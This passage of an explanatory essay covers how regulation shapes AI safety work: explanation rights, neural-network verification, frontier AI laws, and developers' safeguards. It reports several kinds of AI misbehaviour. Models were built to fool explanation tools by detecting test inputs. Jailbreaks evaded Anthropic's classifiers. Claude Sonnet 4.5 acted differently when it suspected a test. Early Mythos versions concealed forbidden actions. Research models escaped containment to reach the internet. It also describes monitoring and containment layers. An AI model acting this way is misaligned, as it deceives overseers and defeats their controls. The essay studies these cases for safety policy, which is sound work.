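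The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. According to the EU court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it held that she was entitled to know how the company had reached the decision about her, in enough detail to understand and challenge it. The court thus found a right to explanation in the article that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had read more narrowly.

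The credit scoring company does not have to reveal its algorithm, but CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims that some of this information is a trade secret, it must give that information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The judgment also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

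### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a model's decision by giving the smallest change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. If x is the person's data, f is the model and y′ is the result the person wanted, the company using the model searches for the x′ that makes d(x, x′) as small as possible while f(x′) = y′, where d measures the size of the change. It can do this by running the model on altered data, so nobody has to understand the model's parameters. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

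The applicant with 440 points needed 60 more, and any of several changes would have been enough. The table gives the size of each change under two measures. Both count five years in a job or one missed payment as one unit, but they scale income differently.

| Change that would have led to approval | Size if $20,000 is one unit | Size if $10,000 is one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $55,000 instead of $40,000 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
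| Eight years in the job instead of two | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| No missed payment, and an income of $45,000 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The lender would tell the applicant to earn more if it used the first scale, and to stay in the job longer if it used the second, though length of employment was the least important factor by the method in Regulation B. All of these answers are true, so which one the applicant gets depends on the scale the lender chooses.

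A true explanation can also leave out the most important fact. Suppose the starting figure of 300 was 360 minus 60 points for the applicant's ZIP code. Moving to another ZIP code would have reversed the decision, yet every row of the table would still be correct. A lender that did not want to discuss ZIP codes, which can stand in for race, could leave them out of the search and report the applicant's income instead.

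### Explanations fitted after the fact

Other methods explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour and reading the reasons from the simple model. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against using these methods for high-stakes decisions. A simple model that always agreed with the complicated one could replace it, so the explanation must sometimes be wrong about what the complicated model does. Rudin recommended models designed to be readable, such as short lists of rules or scoring formulas, and disputed the common belief that they are less accurate. Her case is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, such as credit records, and weaker for images and text.

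Companies could also exploit these methods. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, test a model on altered copies of a person's data, which often don't resemble any real person's data. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that recognised the copies. The models discriminated by race when judging real people but applied a harmless rule to the copies, so the explanations often pointed to harmless factors. Explanations can also be unreliable without deception. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that replacing one word with a synonym could change how researchers interpreted a simplified stand-in for part of a language model, although the language model's output sometimes changed too.

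The duty to explain encouraged research. Wachter and colleagues, for example, published a paper with the GDPR in its title before the regulation applied. But someone who receives an explanation usually cannot compare it with the model, so a plausible reason may satisfy them as well as an accurate one, and it costs the lender less. A rule that accepts plausible explanations therefore creates much more demand for methods of producing them than for methods of checking them. A regulator with access to the model could test the reasons directly. For example, it could take applicants the lender said it refused for low income, raise their recorded incomes, and count how many the model then approved.

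### A collision avoidance system in three megabytes

Aircraft certification led researchers to look for proof. Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Engineers have been developing a successor, ACAS X, with a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. The original design for ACAS Xu looked up the right manoeuvre in a table that took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics. Its developers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table using less than 3 megabytes.

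The prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of previous instruction (five options) and time until the aircraft reach the same height (nine values). Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible instructions: turn gently left, sharply left, gently right or sharply right, or carry on because the aircraft is "clear of conflict". The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters.

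Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this was not enough for a neural network, because there are always untested inputs between the tested ones. They developed a program, also called Reluplex, to prove that no input in a given range could produce a wrong instruction.

### How Reluplex proves a property

Each hidden unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z), so negative values become zero. A tiny network shows why this makes proofs difficult. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and an output y = a + b. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

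A quick method is to bound each unit separately. Neither a nor b can exceed 1, so y cannot exceed 2, which does not settle the question. Splitting the problem into two cases proves the claim. If x is at least 0, then b = 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, then a = 0 and y is again at most 1.

With 300 units there could be up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids examining most of them:

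1. Describe a violation of the property as a set of constraints, such as "the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, and the network's answer is clear of conflict".
2. Treat the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, which may temporarily disagree.
3. Use the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints, to look for values that fit everything else.
4. Repair the ReLUs whose two values disagree.
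5. If the same ReLU needs repairing five times, split the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off.
6. Stop when some input satisfies every constraint, which gives a counterexample, or when every case is impossible, which proves the property.

After Reluplex had split about 10 per cent of the units, the bounds on the rest were often tight enough to settle them all. Given up to four hours for each of eight simple test problems, Reluplex solved them all, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

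### What the proofs covered

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| The network never answers "clear of conflict" in one kind of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
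| The network answers "strong right" when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| At a large vertical separation, the network never advises a sharp turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| At a large vertical separation, after "weak left", the network answers "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in 1 network | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed an error that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex also found that 35 networks violated another property, but the team later judged that behaviour acceptable, so the property had been too strict. Even the successful proofs were not completely certain, because of rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

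Each property also concerns a single instruction, whereas a real encounter involves a long series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied whole encounters by working backwards from collisions, second by second, to see whether the aircraft could have started a safe distance apart. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every instruction and another aircraft that flew in a straight line. Even so, they found encounters in which the prototype networks led to a collision, which showed that the system could fail to prevent collisions even if each instruction met its specification.

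### Larger networks

Proofs have become much faster since 2017. Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and thirteen tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Three of the 2026 tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many of them. Two researchers built the runner-up in two months by having an AI model write the code.

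The winner's results on four sets of problems show what still limits verification. A problem counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample.

| Task | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classification with VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

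VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but its problems allowed only small changes to the pixels of particular photographs. The transformers, which have the same basic design as today's language models, were more than a thousand times smaller but harder to verify. One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer problems. That result deserves caution because ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, and the organisers of the transformer set had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the set was unlikely to expose a false proof.

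Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard tools must fit the whole calculation on one graphics processor. Splitting it between two processors halved the peak memory, but in deeper networks the bounds became too loose to prove much. Splitting only the stored parameters kept the bounds exact and reduced memory use by 34 to 39 per cent.

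A language model also accepts far too many inputs to check one by one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one. A proof is practical only if the property covers a set of inputs whose structure the verifier can use.

The sentence problems show how researchers work around this. They concern medical questions and questions about whether a chatbot is human, and their designers cite EU legislation requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies. The proof applies only to the small network and covers every list within a box drawn around some rewordings of the sentence. It does not guarantee that the language model will put a new rewording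 inside the box.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for machine learning. In a conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explains that engineers normally derive a system's behaviour from written requirements, which is difficult when the behaviour comes from training data. The agency says AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and wants evidence, in proportion to the risk, about the data, the model's performance on new inputs and its robustness.

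EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation in November 2025, partly to implement the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and the agency plans to extend them to generative AI later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance on advanced automation, which may operate without a human present.

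The prospect of certification has drawn companies into verification research. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, gave the competition a set of networks that estimate how long a component will last, because it expects certification authorities to require strong evidence before they approve such products. In 2026 seven tools solved all 62 of its problems.

### What each rule accepts as evidence

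A loan applicant can do little to check the statement they receive, but an aviation authority can demand data, test results and access to the design before a product enters service. Katz and colleagues expected that authority to need more than simulations, so they had a reason to look for proofs. Proofs also gave later researchers a clear target, because an input that makes the network give the wrong instruction either exists or does not. Teams were still competing on the same ACAS Xu networks nine years later.

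Katz and colleagues were responding both to certification needs and to the discovery that tiny changes to an input can fool a neural network, which matters well beyond aviation. They tested properties that the research team, rather than a regulator, had formulated, and no authority had approved the prototype networks. EASA's conference paper includes questions about how a developer has verified a model but does not prescribe formal proof, so developers of lower-risk systems may be able to rely on testing.

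The properties could be precise because the task was narrow. Engineers agree on what a drone should do when another aircraft approaches from the left, and they can describe that situation with five numbers. If the proof fails, they can return to the lookup table and find the 2 gigabytes of memory it needs. A lender that cannot explain a neural network can likewise return to a scoring formula, and if Rudin is right about credit records, it may lose little accuracy.

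## What frontier safety rules demand and what developers built

An aircraft maker that cannot prove a neural network safe can go back to a lookup table, but developers of frontier models have no older method that does the same job. A rule that demanded proof of safety would force them to invent a way to prove it, break the rule or withdraw the model. No government has adopted such a rule. The laws in force since August 2025 mostly require documents, tests and security measures that developers already knew how to produce. Most of the new safeguards in the same period came from companies' own policies or were responses to accidents.

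### The rules and their status

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later, such as demanding access to a model or recalling it.

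A Code of Practice from July 2025 details how developers can comply with the Act. Companies don't have to sign it, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls it the default way to show compliance. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, and Meta declined to sign. Under that chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable, using criteria it writes itself, before putting the model on the market. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

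California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report with each new frontier model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and reporting critical safety incidents. A California State Assembly analysis called this a "very light-touch approach". Goodwin (2025) notes that the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

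New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text, including the ban, with rules close to California's. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

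At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legal duties and that Trump called it morally binding. Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories accept that it may later "make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

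The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A separate executive order of June 2026 calls for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

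### What the clauses ask for

| Demand | EU Act and Code | California (New York's act is similar) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Framework and model reports go to the EU's AI Office | Public framework, public report on each model, incident reports | Reports to a board committee |
| Testing | Full risk assessment before release | Developer describes its own assessments and must follow the description | Monitoring of capabilities, and an outside audit of the controls |
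| Security | Protection of the model against theft and misuse | Developer describes how it secures unreleased models | Controls to stop models hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| Safety case | Not by name, but a written justification that risks are acceptable | No | No |
| Evidence of alignment | Assessment of the risk of losing control, by a method the developer chooses | Description of how it manages models that evade oversight during internal use | Monitoring of alignment, by an unspecified method |

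None of these rules requires a developer to understand what its model computes internally. ALLAI notes that the Code's examples of safeguards include transparency into a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The examples also include techniques that give strong numerical guarantees about a model's behaviour. Nobody has such a technique for a frontier model, but a developer can choose a different example.

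The accord's promise to monitor alignment comes closest to requiring something new, because no reliable measure of alignment exists. But a company can keep the promise with the imperfect tools it has. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and a monitoring tool can meet that standard while missing most of the important problems.

The EU Code puts some pressure on developers to improve. Signatories accept that they will often have to use "at least the state of the art", so a better method at one company could become the standard for the others. They also have to estimate when they will build a model that reaches the next risk tier, and describe the safeguards it would need. This could give researchers advance notice, as the Clean Air Act's deadlines did. However, the state of the art already exists, and the Code only states an aim of encouraging companies to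 go beyond it.

The tiers that developers write for themselves could still create demand for new techniques. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, sets three tiers for loss of control. A model in the top tier is so good at concealment that people cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion by watching its actions and chain of thought. OpenAI also states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. A top-tier model would therefore need some other evidence of control before deployment, which interpretability might supply. But OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and can rewrite them before any model reaches the top tier.

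### A safeguard that a release depended on

Anthropic made a firmer commitment before any of these laws existed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, covers models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised not to release such a model if expert attackers could get catastrophic help from it. This was in effect a technology-forcing rule that Anthropic imposed on itself, because no developer could reliably meet the standard at the time. Users kept finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

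In January 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described a safeguard called constitutional classifiers. It works like this:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but instructions for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model generates thousands of requests and answers on both sides of the line, then translates them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.
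3. Developers train two smaller models on these examples. One classifier screens the user's prompt and the other screens the answer.
4. The answer classifier updates its score after every token and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

The method uses synthetic data because staff can update it quickly, not to protect privacy. If they need to cover a new kind of jailbreak or decide to add another subject, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

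Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Sharma and colleagues then tested a revised version on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In a public challenge that February, four people got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

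Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, including these classifiers. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these safeguards, though it had not established that it was.

Attackers soon found that they could scatter a forbidden question through harmless-looking computer code and have the model reassemble it, or get the model to answer in a private code that looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. In January 2026 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues described a successor that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This catches more attacks but takes more computation, so they first screen exchanges with a linear probe. The probe multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost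 no computation. Only exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious go to the classifier. If the classifier took half as much computation as writing the answer, and the probe passed on 2 per cent of exchanges, the classifier would add only 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 per cent, to the computation needed to write the answers.

| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attacks succeeded | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts by human testers |
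| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |

The attack figures come from different tests, so we can't use them to measure how much safer the successor is. The successor is clearly better in the other two rows. Out of a million harmless requests, the first version would wrongly refuse about 3,800 and the successor about 500.

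Anthropic's policy was a major reason Sharma and colleagues built the first version. The company had promised not to release a certain kind of model without such a defence, and it expected to build such a model soon. Commercial pressure probably mattered more for the successor, because customers dislike false refusals and computing power is expensive. OpenAI had similar reasons to build safeguards. Its policy required them for models with "High" biological capability, and in July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent with a two-stage monitor for dangerous biology. Both companies acted before the EU's duties took effect.

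The classifiers cover a narrow set of subjects. They stop a model from passing on certain knowledge, which Bogen and colleagues would call suppression, but do nothing to make it pursue the right aims.

### Interpretability in assessments before release

Interpretability first played a substantial part in a release assessment in September 2025. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 addressed the problem that the model often recognised tests. In about 13 per cent of the conversations that an automated tester produced, the model said it seemed to be in a test. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave with real users.

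Anthropic's researchers looked for internal signs of this suspicion. They gave the model pairs of prompts, one obviously artificial and one realistic, and recorded its activations. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction v that roughly represents "this is a test". During the safety tests, they changed the model's activations from h to h − αv, where α sets the strength, so that it was less likely to treat the situation as artificial.

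With the suspicion suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some tests, though in most cases it still did no worse than earlier Claude models. The finding did not stop the release, but it changed how much Anthropic could trust its test scores and gave later developers a reason to make their tests more realistic.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions of the model occasionally took actions they were not supposed to take and then covered them up. Using interpretability methods, researchers found that internal features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes, which is evidence that the cover-ups were not simple mistakes. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's skill at hacking, not because of these incidents.

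In these two cases, interpretability helped developers understand evidence they already had. Neither Anthropic's policy nor any law made the release depend on an interpretability result. Linear probes have become more widespread because they take little compute, though a probe detects a pattern without showing how the model produced it.

### OpenAI's pauses and containment

OpenAI changed how it trains models in 2026 after several of its systems misbehaved. Its post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

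A more serious incident followed involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It also found early evidence that a model called Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.) OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while staff gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

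The same announcement describes a layered monitoring system. Activation classifiers, which read a model's internal activity, run on every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. This is far more than the 1 per cent for Anthropic's newer classifiers, but those check conversations for a few dangerous subjects, while OpenAI's investigators check long tasks for many kinds of misconduct.

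On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger safeguards "during development, irrespective of deployment plans".

The new controls did not prevent another failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the measures now in place. Frontier training runs have no live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to continually search for gaps in the containment, which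 staff can then close.

OpenAI also began to adopt safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe these as organised arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use and that can withstand criticism. During the September pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. By November the company required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

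OpenAI explains these changes by citing incidents, its own thresholds and rapid progress in its models, not legal duties. Most of the new measures apply known security methods, such as isolating a computer from the network. The monitoring draws more on recent research because it depends on reading a model's activations and reasoning.

### What the laws added

The dates of companies' safety frameworks show that little of this practice began with the law. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions then in force at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions predate the final EU Code, and all five predate the signing of SB 53. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, most large developers promised to publish such frameworks. Companies may also have been preparing for the laws, since the EU adopted its AI Act that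 year.

The Code's drafters built on these practices. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared each measure in the third draft with companies' public documents and collected the matching passages. The comparison suggests that much of the Code matched what leading companies had already said they would do, though a written policy does not prove that a company follows it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code will still push companies towards safer practices because it turns general duties into concrete standards.

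OpenAI's documents help to distinguish what the law requires from what the company chose to do. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "baseline legal requirements" and mainly describes how OpenAI assesses risks, handles incidents and assigns responsibility. The pauses and the extra safeguards for Astra fall under the Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that may go further.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The EU Code then named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, which appears to be why OpenAI's legal framework includes it. But OpenAI writes that it is "still in the early stages" of developing a way to assess this risk, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

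The laws also give some force to promises that used to be voluntary. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In Europe, enforcement depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to question what developers send it. The researchers who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and pointed out that its hiring rules made it hard to compete for experts.

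### How much research the rules have paid for

Nobody can yet show that these laws increased safety research, because no good series of figures exists. None of the laws requires companies to report how much they spend on alignment or interpretability, or how many people work on them. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, about double his estimate for 2022, and that another 500 did related work such as policy. The growth in technical staff happened before any of the laws took effect, so the laws could have contributed to it only if people were anticipating them. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2 per cent of AI research papers in the years up to 2023 were about safety.

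Companies' promises are a poor substitute for such figures. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on aligning superhuman AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. The 20 per cent that OpenAI now devotes to monitoring is a larger commitment in practice, but it goes towards running a safeguard, not research.

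### Commitments that companies loosened

Companies can relax the safety rules they write for themselves. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer cover theft by sophisticated insiders. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company argued that stopping alone, while less careful rivals continued, could leave the world less safe. It still publishes safety plans and risk reports, and according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said in August that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed. Anthropic kept using the classifiers,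 but the promise it withdrew was the part of the policy most like a technology-forcing rule.

These changes are easy to understand, because a company that keeps a costly promise alone may lose customers to those that made none, whereas a binding rule raises costs for every company at once. California's law does little to change that incentive, since a developer must follow its published framework but can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The EU Code is stricter because a signatory's framework must remain at least state of the art after any change. American carmakers who wanted more time in the 1970s had to convince the EPA that the technology was not available.

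## The argument that safety requirements would create demand

No law yet makes the release of a frontier model depend on progress in alignment or interpretability. Supporters of such a law can argue that companies would then fund the research they needed to get their models released, as organisations did when privacy rules stood in their way. That argument has five premises:

1. Privacy constraints caused technical advances that would otherwise have come later or not at all.
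2. They did so by blocking a valuable product that a new technique could unblock.
3. Safety requirements can block frontier models in the same way.
4. Researchers can develop adequate alignment and interpretability techniques with the effort and time available.
5. A model that meets the requirement is safer for it.

Premises 4 and 5 depend on the science of alignment. The first three are about incentives and can be tested against the historical record.

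### What the privacy record supports

The table summarises how much a privacy constraint contributed to each technique.

| Technique | Invention | Improvement | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Little, as it came from cryptography | Unclear | Strong at the Census Bureau, some elsewhere |
| Federated learning | Strong, but the constraint was mainly ethical | Strong, alongside practical problems with phones | Strong for hospitals, partly ethical at Google |
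| Synthetic data | Strong for official statistics | Mixed, as much came from better generative models | Strong for official statistics, little for training language models |
| Machine unlearning | Partial, as some methods are older | Strong | Weak, as developers can offer output filters |

Premise 1 is therefore true of some advances and false of others. Differential privacy would probably have appeared at about the same time without any privacy law, while research on unlearning would probably have been slower. The patent studies also give clearer evidence that the GDPR redirected research than that it increased it. That distinction matters less for safety, because many supporters of safety rules would welcome a shift from making models more capable to making them safer. But a rule could also draw researchers away from safety research that no rule requires.

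Premise 2 fits fewer cases. It holds for the Census Bureau's synthetic business database and for hospitals that use federated learning because they cannot pool their records. But the definition of differential privacy did not result from a blocked product, and researchers improved unlearning before any authority had required it. Most companies subject to the GDPR bought record-keeping software.

A block also has to be one that somebody checks. The Census Bureau, for example, kept using swapping until its own staff tested it.

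### What large revenues do to the choice

A frontier model can earn far more than most regulated products, so its developer has more reason to look for a way to comply and to try every alternative. Suppose again that a firm's product is worth 100 and breaks a new rule. Research into a compliant technique costs 20 and has a 0.6 chance of success. The firm could also lobby against the rule, which costs 40 and has a 0.7 chance of success, or spend 50 on moving out of the rule's reach and keep 80 per cent of its revenue. The last column repeats the calculation for a product worth 1,000. All the numbers are illustrative.

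| Response | Product worth 100 | Product worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 40 | 580 |
| Lobbying | 30 | 660 |
| Research and lobbying at once | 28 | 820 |
| Relocation | 30 | 750 |
| Breaking the rule, with a 0.9 chance of a fine of 100 | 10 | 910 |
| Paper compliance at a cost of 5, where the rule accepts it | 95 | 995 |

If firms cannot comply through paperwork alone, the firm with the smaller product does research. Costs hardly matter to the firm with the larger product, so it chooses whatever is most likely to protect its revenue. It pays for both research and lobbying, because together they give it a 0.88 chance that at least one works. High revenues therefore support research, as the argument assumes, but only if the firm cannot avoid it by producing documents or paying a small fine.

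A fine has to grow with revenue to deter larger firms. If the fine were 1,000 instead of 100, breaking the rule would be worth only 100 to the larger firm. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that penalties should depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. A regulator that can stop a release can avoid the problem, because the developer then loses the revenue from that release.

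How well a company can avoid a rule by moving abroad depends on what the rule covers. The GDPR applies to any company that serves people in the EU, so moving the head office achieves little. A rule on training is easier to escape, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Abiri cites a survey in which 43 per cent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but founders have a reason to say so while governments are deciding what to regulate. OpenAI's chief executive warned in 2023 that the company might leave the EU over its AI rules, but it has since written a framework to comply with them.

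Opponents have had more success before rules take effect. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have blocked dangerous releases, and New York's legislators removed a similar ban from their own bill. Any strict federal law would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

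China has gone further than the United States in making companies wait for approval. Its 2023 rules require a security assessment and a content review before release, and Abiri reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies had standardised their documentation. The rule did block a valuable product, but companies seem to have got later ones approved through better paperwork.

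The best evidence for premise 3 remains Anthropic's promise not to release a certain kind of model without strong safeguards. That promise led the company to develop constitutional classifiers, which shows that a safety requirement can work as the argument describes. However, Anthropic wrote the requirement itself, with a fairly good idea of what it could build.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

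A requirement can also fail because it applies to the wrong company. One company usually builds a general-purpose model, and others adapt it for uses such as medical advice. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that regulating only the companies that adapt the model can backfire, even though the risks depend on the use.

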